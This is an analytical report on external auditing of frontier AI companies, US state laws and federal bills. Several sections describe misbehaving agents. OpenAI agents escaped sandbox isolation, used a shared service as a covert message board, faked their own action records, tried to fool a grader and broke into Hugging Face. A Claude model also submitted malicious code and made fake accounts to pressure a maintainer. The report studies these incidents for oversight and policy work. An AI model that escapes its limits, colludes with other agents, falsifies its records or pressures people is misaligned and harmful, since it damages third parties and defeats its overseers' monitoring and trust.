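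The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even by sharing them with an evaluator. It can also use a confidentiality rule to punish candour, and outsiders who can't see the material can't tell which happened. Either way, employees who are unsure what they're allowed to share may tell evaluators less, which would make interviews poorer evidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, which might help if employees trusted them.

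### Whether METR is independent enough

A month before Anthropic published its terms, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) answered with a flat no. Its main objection is that METR lacks independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges argues that rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. METR also accepts free tokens, which companies normally sell. Some of its funding came through a RAND Corporation programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.

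METR's funding addresses part of this concern. It takes no money from AI companies, refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, and has a policy of disclosing conflicts it can't remove. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money to survive. The donated tokens are harder to judge. Evaluators need tokens to test models, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have ample computing power, but relying on tokens that a company can withdraw is still a form of dependence. A pooled fund could pay for them instead. Anthropic says it would like such a fund, or governments, to pay for evaluation in the long run, though for now it pays another of its evaluators, Accenture, directly.

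None of this removes the social ties. Many people with the necessary expertise have worked at these companies or hold shares in them, so a strict rule against such ties might leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and require a gap between working for a developer and auditing it. They don't propose a rule about friendships, which worry SE Gyges most.

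SE Gyges also doubts that an organisation of about 35 people could even record what a company of thousands is doing. Six people can't watch everything at Anthropic, but auditors rarely try to watch everything. They take samples. Checking 60 randomly chosen decisions would give them about a 95% chance of finding a fault that affected one in 20, provided they recognised it when they saw it. Sampling is much less likely to catch a single hidden training run or one catastrophic mistake.

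The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement with the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. METR has similar access, but Anthropic let it in voluntarily and can make it leave, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. METR also can't order anyone to act on its criticisms, though it can publish them. The right to publish gives it some influence, since expelling it would be embarrassing. But METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies had affected its choices in the spring pilot, including how hard it resisted redactions.

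METR has long resisted being called an auditor. In an early statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it wrote that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, and that it had not meant to claim it was providing meaningful oversight. It described its tests of those models as informal pilots and said its priority was the science of evaluation. METR has since gained much more access but no more legal authority.

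### Checking claims or producing evidence

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, raises a different objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to confirm or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. For instance, a company may report good scores on alignment tests simply because training has taught the model to do well on them.

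Cotra wants outside evaluators to work more like scientists. They would choose important questions, devise ways to investigate them, and publish as much of the evidence as they could. Competitors could then copy safety methods that worked, and scientists with no stake in faster progress could help set standards. Readers could also tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, which would partly answer SE Gyges.

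A financial audit is an imperfect model for auditing AI companies. Accountants check a company's books against settled rules, such as when a sale counts as income, and they have accepted ways to decide how large an error must be to matter. Two competent accountants with the same records should usually agree. No comparable rules determine when the risk from a model is "low", and Brundage and colleagues concede that there is no consensus on how much a model must improve before it needs a new audit. Even with Anthropic's private data, METR could only call it plausible that the July models had crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research, and an accounting-style check could not have settled whether they had.

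Even without settled standards, an auditor can do some of an accountant's work. It can confirm that a company ran the tests it reported, didn't leave out the bad results and followed its own release procedure. Those checks would catch negligence, which several recent incidents suggest is common enough to be worth catching. They would not establish that the tests could have detected a dangerous model, and evaluators need the kind of research Cotra describes to do that.

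Brundage and colleagues think public disclosure can't replace confidential audits, because some details would help attackers or competitors. Cotra accepts that full transparency is impossible, and Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's November assessment show how far practice can fall short of it. When a committee of Britain's House of Commons asked about the redactions, Anthropic replied on 4 December that it could not provide the unredacted report. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted on the company's behalf that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR’s work", and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

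Someone other than METR could check the evidence without publishing it. Brundage and colleagues propose that, at AAL-3, an oversight body receive the complete reports and inspect the auditors' work. That body could tell the public whether METR's conclusions followed from the evidence without revealing commercial secrets. But it would need the right to demand the documents, and under a voluntary arrangement the company decides whether to hand them over.

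## Audits required by law: Illinois, with California and New York

Illinois requires the largest frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315) on 6 July 2026, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described it as the only AI law in the United States with such a requirement. The auditor checks whether a company has complied with the Act and kept its published promises, but does not have to judge whether the company's tests could have found a dangerous ability.

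### Which developers the law covers, and what they must publish

A frontier developer is anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Only large frontier developers need an auditor, so a start-up with little revenue could train a very capable model without one.

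The law covers catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. The harm thresholds are far lower than those in OpenAI's framework, which starts at thousands of people. But the last condition appears to exclude cyberattacks in which a criminal closely directs the model, one of the main ways people could misuse these models.

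The duties start at different times:

| Duty | Who must do it | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | 1 January 2027 |
| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | All frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
| File a statement of ownership and contacts with the state | Large developers | 1 January 2027 |
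| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | 1 January 2028 |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Large developers | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if later |

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including its capability thresholds, the safeguards it applies when a model might be dangerous, its use of outside assessors, the security of its weights and the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. The Act doesn't set the thresholds. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

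A large developer must summarise in its transparency report its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report. The developer must also send the state's emergency management agency a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public can't obtain those summaries or individual incident reports through freedom-of-information requests.

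### The auditor's job

The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier safety. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The company still chooses and pays its auditor. The Act has no rule about friendships or past employment, and critics have raised such ties as a concern about METR.

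The company must give the auditor all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it has published under the Act. It can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. The Act does not mention a right to run the model, so an auditor who wanted to run it would have to argue that checking compliance required it.

The auditor's report must state whether the company has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the method and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a copy with appropriate redactions, for instance to protect trade secrets or public safety. The Act sets no deadline for completing the audit, so the first reports might not appear until well into 2028 or later.

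Even the attorney general and the emergency agency are entitled only to a redacted copy. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so lawmakers apparently expected that these offices might obtain one, but the Act doesn't guarantee them access. That falls short of what Brundage and colleagues wanted, which was for an oversight body to see the complete reports.

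The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit, failing to report an incident and breaking the company's own framework. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for Anthropic or OpenAI. An unfavourable audit does not itself bring a fine, but the attorney general could use it to find violations.

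### Did the company keep its promises, or were its tests any good?

Section 10 of the Act calls for an "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". Those requirements include having a framework that covers the ten matters, following it and publishing the required reports. None of them sets a standard for how good a test must be. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, similarly describes the law as a check on compliance that covers neither the model's abilities nor the adequacy of its safeguards.

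Parts of the text would let an ambitious auditor do somewhat more. Section 10 also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could object if a company claimed, on the basis of a few weak tests, that its model couldn't help make a weapon. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a company that had followed normal industry practice could probably rely on that exemption.

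Section 10 defines what an auditor must do in Illinois. Section 17 lets companies comply by following an equivalent federal law, which must require audits of a company's "assessment of catastrophic risks". That wording suggests a broader inquiry, but it only sets a condition for recognising a federal law.

Suppose a company promises in its framework to give every new model 60 problems in planning virology experiments, with one attempt at each, and to add safeguards if the model solves at least 30. The latest model solves 12. The auditor confirms from the logs that the company ran all 60 problems on the right version of the model and that the published score matches. The auditor also regrades a sample of the answers and checks that the responsible manager saw the result before approving the release. The auditor then reports, accurately, that the company complied.

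The same model could have solved 45 problems with a scientific literature search tool and several attempts at each. The company never promised to provide either, so the auditor had no deviation to report. But a member of the public who heard that the model had "passed its safety audit" would badly misjudge the danger.

Small changes to the story show which failures each kind of audit would catch:

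| What the company did | Audit of compliance | Audit of the tests' validity |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the promised test, with weak elicitation | Finds no problem | Finds that the test misses the ability |
| Ran 40 problems but reported 60 | Finds a violation | Finds the missing data and the weak elicitation |
| Ran the promised test but concealed another result of 45 | Could find a misleading statement, if the auditor sees the other result | Could find the ability even without seeing that result |
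| Promised "the best available elicitation" but allowed one attempt | Depends on how the auditor interprets the promise | Finds that the test misses the ability |

To audit validity, a second team could try to beat the company's score, or the auditor could plant a hidden ability in a model for the company's testers to find. Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* also proposes making companies publicly defend their elicitation. A company could include such a defence in its Illinois framework, but the law doesn't require it.

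A company might even have a reason to promise little in its framework, because it can be fined for breaking it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out that companies already use phrases such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which no auditor can meaningfully check. Public revisions do at least let critics see when a company weakens a promise. The centre also wants other states to set standards for what counts as an adequate framework, which would give auditors firmer criteria to apply.

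### How California and New York differ

Illinois is the third state to adopt what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as a common template. California's Senate Bill 53 came first, followed by New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Takes effect 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
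| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblowers | Protected, with a right to sue over retaliation | No separate section in the Act | Protected, but the Act itself creates no right to sue |
| Largest fine for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

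New York nearly had an audit requirement too. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, the audit clause was dropped after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. The amended Act, which Hochul signed in March 2026, brings New York's law closer to California's. The law firm Akerman notes that neither state has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. Enforcement in both states depends more on an incident, a whistleblower or an investigation revealing a breach.

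The incident rules also have gaps that would leave many near misses unreported. In Illinois, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Employees have the strongest remedy in California, where they can sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Illinois protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. This provision doesn't cover reports to outside auditors or evaluators. A separate clause protects any employee who discloses a violation of the Act in good faith, but a model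 can be dangerous even if no one has broken the law. An employee in the position of Tomek Korbak, who said OpenAI had dismissed him over his communication with METR, couldn't count on the first Illinois provision for protection.

California has since created a voluntary system of outside assessment. CIO Dive reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September 2026. Senate Bill 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, provides for independent verification organisations to assess AI systems, with working groups to help identify safety standards. The other bill creates a register of AI auditors. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, only registered auditors will be allowed to offer AI audits.

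A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of Senate Bill 813 distinguished minimum standards for complying with the law from advanced safety standards reflecting emerging best practice. California's system could therefore go further than the Illinois audit if its eventual standards cover the quality of tests, although a company could avoid that scrutiny by not taking part.

### Outside testing in Europe and the Paris Call

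The European Union's approach has outsiders test the model itself. In July 2025, the European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks, in addition to their own testing. They can skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already met the code's conditions, or if they looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, they have to allow for the added uncertainty.

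The code also sets standards for the tests, under which elicitation should be state of the art, match what likely attackers could do and reduce the risk of sandbagging. The company in the virology example would have struggled to meet these standards with one attempt per problem and no tools. The AI Act's timetable gave the Commission power to enforce the underlying duties from August 2026. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, though the AI Act still applies to it.

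The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is much weaker. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company could therefore skip outside testing and say that it wasn't appropriate. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the call on 9 November 2026. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

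### Federal bills that could override the states

Congress could replace the state laws before the first Illinois audit. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that Congress write the three states' rules into federal law and then override the state laws. That week, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also have had the federal government license and oversee the auditors.

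The draft text of *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" with reference to a model's anticipated benefits. Illinois has no comparable standard. An auditor applying such a standard would need to judge whether a company's safeguards were good enough, and therefore whether its tests were good enough.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on whether auditors remained independent of the AI industry. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions"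 and its narrower override of state law.

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Senators were negotiating a separate draft in September. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), that draft would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Congress has passed none of these proposals, and any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

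### The arguments for and against

The technology trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed the Illinois audit requirement as premature, arguing that there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replied that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, that the law will create demand for auditing expertise and that the required audit is modest.

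Eighteen months of preparation might train more auditors, which would help with an audit of compliance, since comparing logs with a published promise is mostly ordinary auditing work. It would do little for an audit of validity, because nobody yet knows how to establish the upper limit of what a model can do. The Illinois audit is feasible largely because it doesn't require auditors to establish that limit.

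Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer make a broader case against state regulation in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*. They argue that costly laws in a few Democratic states would hold back innovation and let those states impose their preferences on the country. The audit itself should cost little by these companies' standards. Brundage and colleagues put their most basic kind of audit at up to $600,000, or 0.12% of revenue for a company at the Illinois threshold, although the legally required audit would differ in scope. Conflicting rules from dozens of states could cost far more. For now, though, the three laws are similar enough that a company can often satisfy all of them by following the strictest, for example by reporting every incident within 72 hours.

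Supporters value a common minimum standard. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* observes that much of the California law requires what major companies already claim to do, which puts competitors on more equal terms. That may help explain why Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, since a careful company gains if its rivals must bear the same costs. It also suggests that the law may change less at those two companies than at others. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

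The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which stake their reputations on a client's figures. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the books of the energy company Enron. The example shows that auditors have reason to be careful, but also that an audit can reassure the public about a company that is about to fail.

A compliance audit can't justify as much trust as some supporters of the law expect, because a company with poor tests can pass it. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, said governments build safeguards "so everyday people can trust that these technologies are safe", the Daily Herald reported. Auditors could reduce the risk of false assurance by stating prominently that they had not examined whether the tests would detect a dangerous ability.

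The audit records may prove as useful as the auditors' conclusions. A company must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as a model is deployed and for five years afterwards, so investigators could later try to obtain it. Without it, they might have little evidence. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies before its agents attacked Hugging Face. It also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. An earlier audit could have given the state a dated, independent account of whether OpenAI was following its published framework.

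## Incident disclosure: the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July and published a technical report on 26 August. The same day, three outside investigators published their own account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). As Platformer noted, nothing required OpenAI to make so much public. The two reports describe behaviour that no earlier test had revealed, but they can't show how common it is.

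### How the attack developed

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a secret code. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of them, and some are probably impossible. Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

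Agents that were stuck looked for other approaches, and some discovered that an internal service supplying software to all the agents could also carry messages. About 1,200 agents used it as a message board, and by 13 July they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

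Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes without using the flaws. They could have submitted the codes and received full marks, but they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed that a grader would check their records and disqualify them. OpenAI had set up no such check, but the agents spent days trying to get past it, and attacked Hugging Face partly to look for clues about how it worked.

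About 700 agents took part in the attack. They ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, announced the breach on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. On 20 July, after an alert about suspicious activity inside its own systems, OpenAI found evidence that the attackers were its agents.

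OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, they found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the software service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. According to its report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the importance of the agents' messages at the time. These warnings may be the most useful part of the disclosure for other developers, because each was a chance to prevent the attack.

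### What the investigators saw and how they read it

Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and questioned nine of its researchers. They agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators couldn't run the research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

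The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. To find out how much was missing, they took a random sample of messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found only three of the agents behind 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and estimated that the selection contained about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300, and the investigators traced 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent. The extra data changed the findings, because the investigators did not learn until their third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own records.

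Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read, and many ran to millions of tokens. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of free credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol search, classify and summarise them. They read only selected passages themselves. Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack. It made errors, such as inventing differences between two sets of transcripts, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One summary did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies by Sol but were not confident that they would have noticed them.

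The message counts are more reliable than the findings about motives because they come from simple searches of the board. Sol classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled about 60 as mainly wanting to learn about the grader and about 30 as mainly wanting solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not check these labels closely and thought the two motives often overlapped. OpenAI's report describes the attack as an attempt to steal answers. If the investigators are right, keeping answers off the internet would not have removed the main incentive.

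A conflict about the records also remains unresolved. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their set, in which an agent had faked the recorded result of an action. All the cases they found were small tests, apparently in preparation for deceiving the grader rather than people. OpenAI's report states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Both accounts can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators.

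OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to 30 excerpts and withheld details such as the agents' budgets and how it trained the research model. The investigators stated that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also acknowledged that they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in when making some of their judgement calls.

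### What earlier tests had not shown

METR already knew from its June test that Sol cheated a lot. The attack showed that agents meant to work separately could organise themselves to cheat together. They appointed coordinators, divided up the work and introduced signed messages to prevent impersonation. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances so that others could learn from the results. Wijk and colleagues thought the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long run. A safety case based on one agent's abilities may therefore underestimate what a thousand agents can do together.

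The agents usually understood that they were exceeding their instructions. One reasoned that "the user only authorizes target server", but such reservations seldom changed what agents did. Another justified continuing with "task impossible, peers doing it". One agent refused to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered the plan manipulative. A search of all the transcripts found that three to six agents considered alerting a human and none did.

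OpenAI reviewed millions of past training runs after the attack showed it what to look for. In one, an agent meant to recreate a piece of software had found a way to copy the original, and training had rewarded it. Over a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed systems they had no permission to use, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply. These findings are evidence about the cause of the behaviour as well as the behaviour itself, but they come only from OpenAI.

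### When the evaluation is the hazard

OpenAI asked the investigators to consider whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour, and they essentially concluded that it had. Impossible tasks gave agents a reason to cheat, hacking tasks led them to search for software and instructions they weren't supposed to have, and the size of the test gave them many potential partners.

Some of the conditions that made the test dangerous were also good elicitation practice. OpenAI had switched off filters that would have blocked hacking and had let some agents reason for far longer than its customers can. It found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the message board. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI's production software and instructions reduced a model's tendency to compromise outside infrastructure more than 100-fold.

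That reduction suggests that ordinary customers faced a much smaller risk than OpenAI's own researchers did. But capability tests have to run without those protections, so the developer has to contain the test instead. OpenAI has since restricted network access and expanded its monitoring of visible reasoning. It says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about their plans, but OpenAI designed the expanded monitoring after learning what had gone wrong. Removing the impossible tasks would also help, and would barely affect what the tests measure, because those tasks can't distinguish a strong model from a weak one.

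AISI's hacking test the same month was hazardous in a similar way because internet access was on and safeguards were off. During the test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people. According to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI reported that no harm resulted.

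In AISI's replays of the scenario, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated. If that belief explained the attack, the model should have attacked less often when told that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, but the attack rate did not fall. This is good evidence against the explanation, although the model may not have believed what it was told. Unlike the original incident, the replays had a known number of opportunities to attack, so AISI could calculate an attack rate, though it applies only to that scenario.

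### Later disclosures

OpenAI later published more cases of its agents misbehaving. By 16 October the total had reached 19, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government learned of the breach only in September. The prime minister described its direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". A count of known incidents made in July or August would have omitted it.

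### What a count of incidents measures

A single well-documented incident is strong evidence that a propensity exists. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could not argue that its agents would never attack an outside company. How often they would do so is much harder to establish, because the number of published incidents is a product of four quantities:

published incidents = N × r × d × s

Here N is the number of runs, r is the true rate of incidents per run, d is the share of incidents that the company detects, and s is the share of those that it publishes. Readers usually know only the product. In this invented example, the company publishes everything it detects:

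| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 1 million | 2 million |
| True incidents | 100 | 80 |
| Share detected | 20% | 50% |
| Reported incidents | 20 | 40 |
| Reported incidents per million runs | 20 | 20 |
| True incidents per million runs | 100 | 40 |

The number of reports doubles even though the true number of incidents falls by a fifth. Dividing by the number of runs doesn't fix the problem, because the reported rate stays the same while the true rate falls by 60%. A company that had kept its poor monitoring would have reported only 16 incidents in the second year and would have looked safer.

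The same uncertainty affects OpenAI's 19 cases. Its agents may have behaved worse in May and June than later, or OpenAI may have searched those months more thoroughly after the attack. A fall in reports could also mean incidents have become harder to detect. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which Cotra wrote in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

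Even for this one attack, the rate depends on which agents are counted as having had an opportunity to join. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, the 700 that joined were about 2% of them, but OpenAI has withheld the exact number. Among the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. The 2% figure is a better guide to how often a run ended in an attack under those conditions, while the 90% figure is a better guide to what such agents do once they find one another. The 700 participants are not independent pieces of evidence, because they were influencing one another, so a public list might reasonably count the whole attack as one incident.

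Companies can estimate how many incidents they miss by searching twice. Suppose automated monitors find 30 incidents and a separate staff review finds 20, with 10 on both lists. The monitors caught half of the incidents that staff found, which suggests they catch about half of all incidents. The total would then be about 60, and the company would know about 40 of them. This estimate assumes the two searches miss incidents independently. If both searches tend to miss well-hidden incidents, the true total is higher. Companies can also estimate the detection rate by staging incidents and counting how many the monitors catch, though staged incidents may be easier to spot.

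### Proposals for reporting duties

METR's president, Chris Painter, testified about the attack to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), he argued that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems". He also discussed patterns across the industry and how to anticipate future incidents.

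The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a procedure METR had already proposed. Companies would systematically log incidents and investigate the most serious ones to learn what motivated the agents and how training or deployment had produced those motives. Ideally, independent researchers would run these investigations or at least review them. A complete log would give researchers a better sample than the cases a company chooses to publish, but it would still contain only incidents the company had detected.

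Others want disclosure to be a legal duty. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the attack showed a need for better rules on sharing information. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would include incident reporting, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*. State rules already require reports of some serious incidents but leave out many near misses, such as the warnings OpenAI had before the attack.

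Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the September hearing, plans a bill to make developers pay for damage their agents cause, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Law professor Paul Ohm testified that existing law may already offer some remedies, Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. The day before the hearing, an advocacy group sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, seeking an order to keep the company's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

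Liability would give developers a reason to prevent attacks, but it could make them reluctant to search old records for attacks that nobody has noticed. A reporting duty has the same weakness if it applies only to incidents a company knows about. Regulators would also need to require a minimum level of monitoring for the incident counts to be informative. They could ask each company to state how many runs it had searched, by what methods, and what share of staged incidents those methods caught. If companies also reported when each incident occurred and when they discovered it, regulators could estimate how much the latest counts were likely to rise.

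People also disagree about how much evidence companies should release. Hawley complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Representative Greg Casar called OpenAI's answers to Congress insufficient because the company had not released its logs. Full logs could reveal working attack methods and private data, which is a reason to give them to investigators without publishing them.

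A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* proposed giving investigators the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. If companies would not grant it voluntarily, the law could require it for incidents above a certain severity. Investigators with that power could have examined OpenAI's missed warnings in May and June without worrying that a critical report might keep them from being invited back.

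## Conservative limits on development

If tests may understate what a model can do, a developer can allow for the error by setting its red line at a lower score, as Barnett and Thiergart recommended. But a line low enough to be safe will also stop many harmless models.

### Where to put the line

Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it can solve half of a set of hacking tasks. Better elicitation has raised an unchanged model's score about fourteenfold before, from 5% to 71%, so a developer that wants to allow for another gain of that size should act at

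50% ÷ 14.2 ≈ 3.5%

This is only a rough guide. A model that starts at 10% can't improve fourteenfold, because no score can exceed 100%. Working in odds avoids this problem. The earlier improvement multiplied the odds of success by about 46, and the same improvement would take a model from about 2.1% to 50%. The next improvement could also be larger or smaller than the last.

A threshold as low as 3.5% is hard to apply with a small test. On 100 tasks, a model crosses it by solving four. A model with a true success rate of 2% will do that by luck about 14% of the time, and one with a true rate of 5% will fall short about 26% of the time. With 1,000 tasks, each error would happen less than 2% of the time, but this would require writing 900 more tasks.

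The larger cost is false alarms. In this invented example, a developer tests 100 models, ten of which would be dangerous with better elicitation:

| Score at which the developer stops | Dangerous models stopped, out of 10 | Harmless models stopped, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0 |
| 20% | 5 | 5 |
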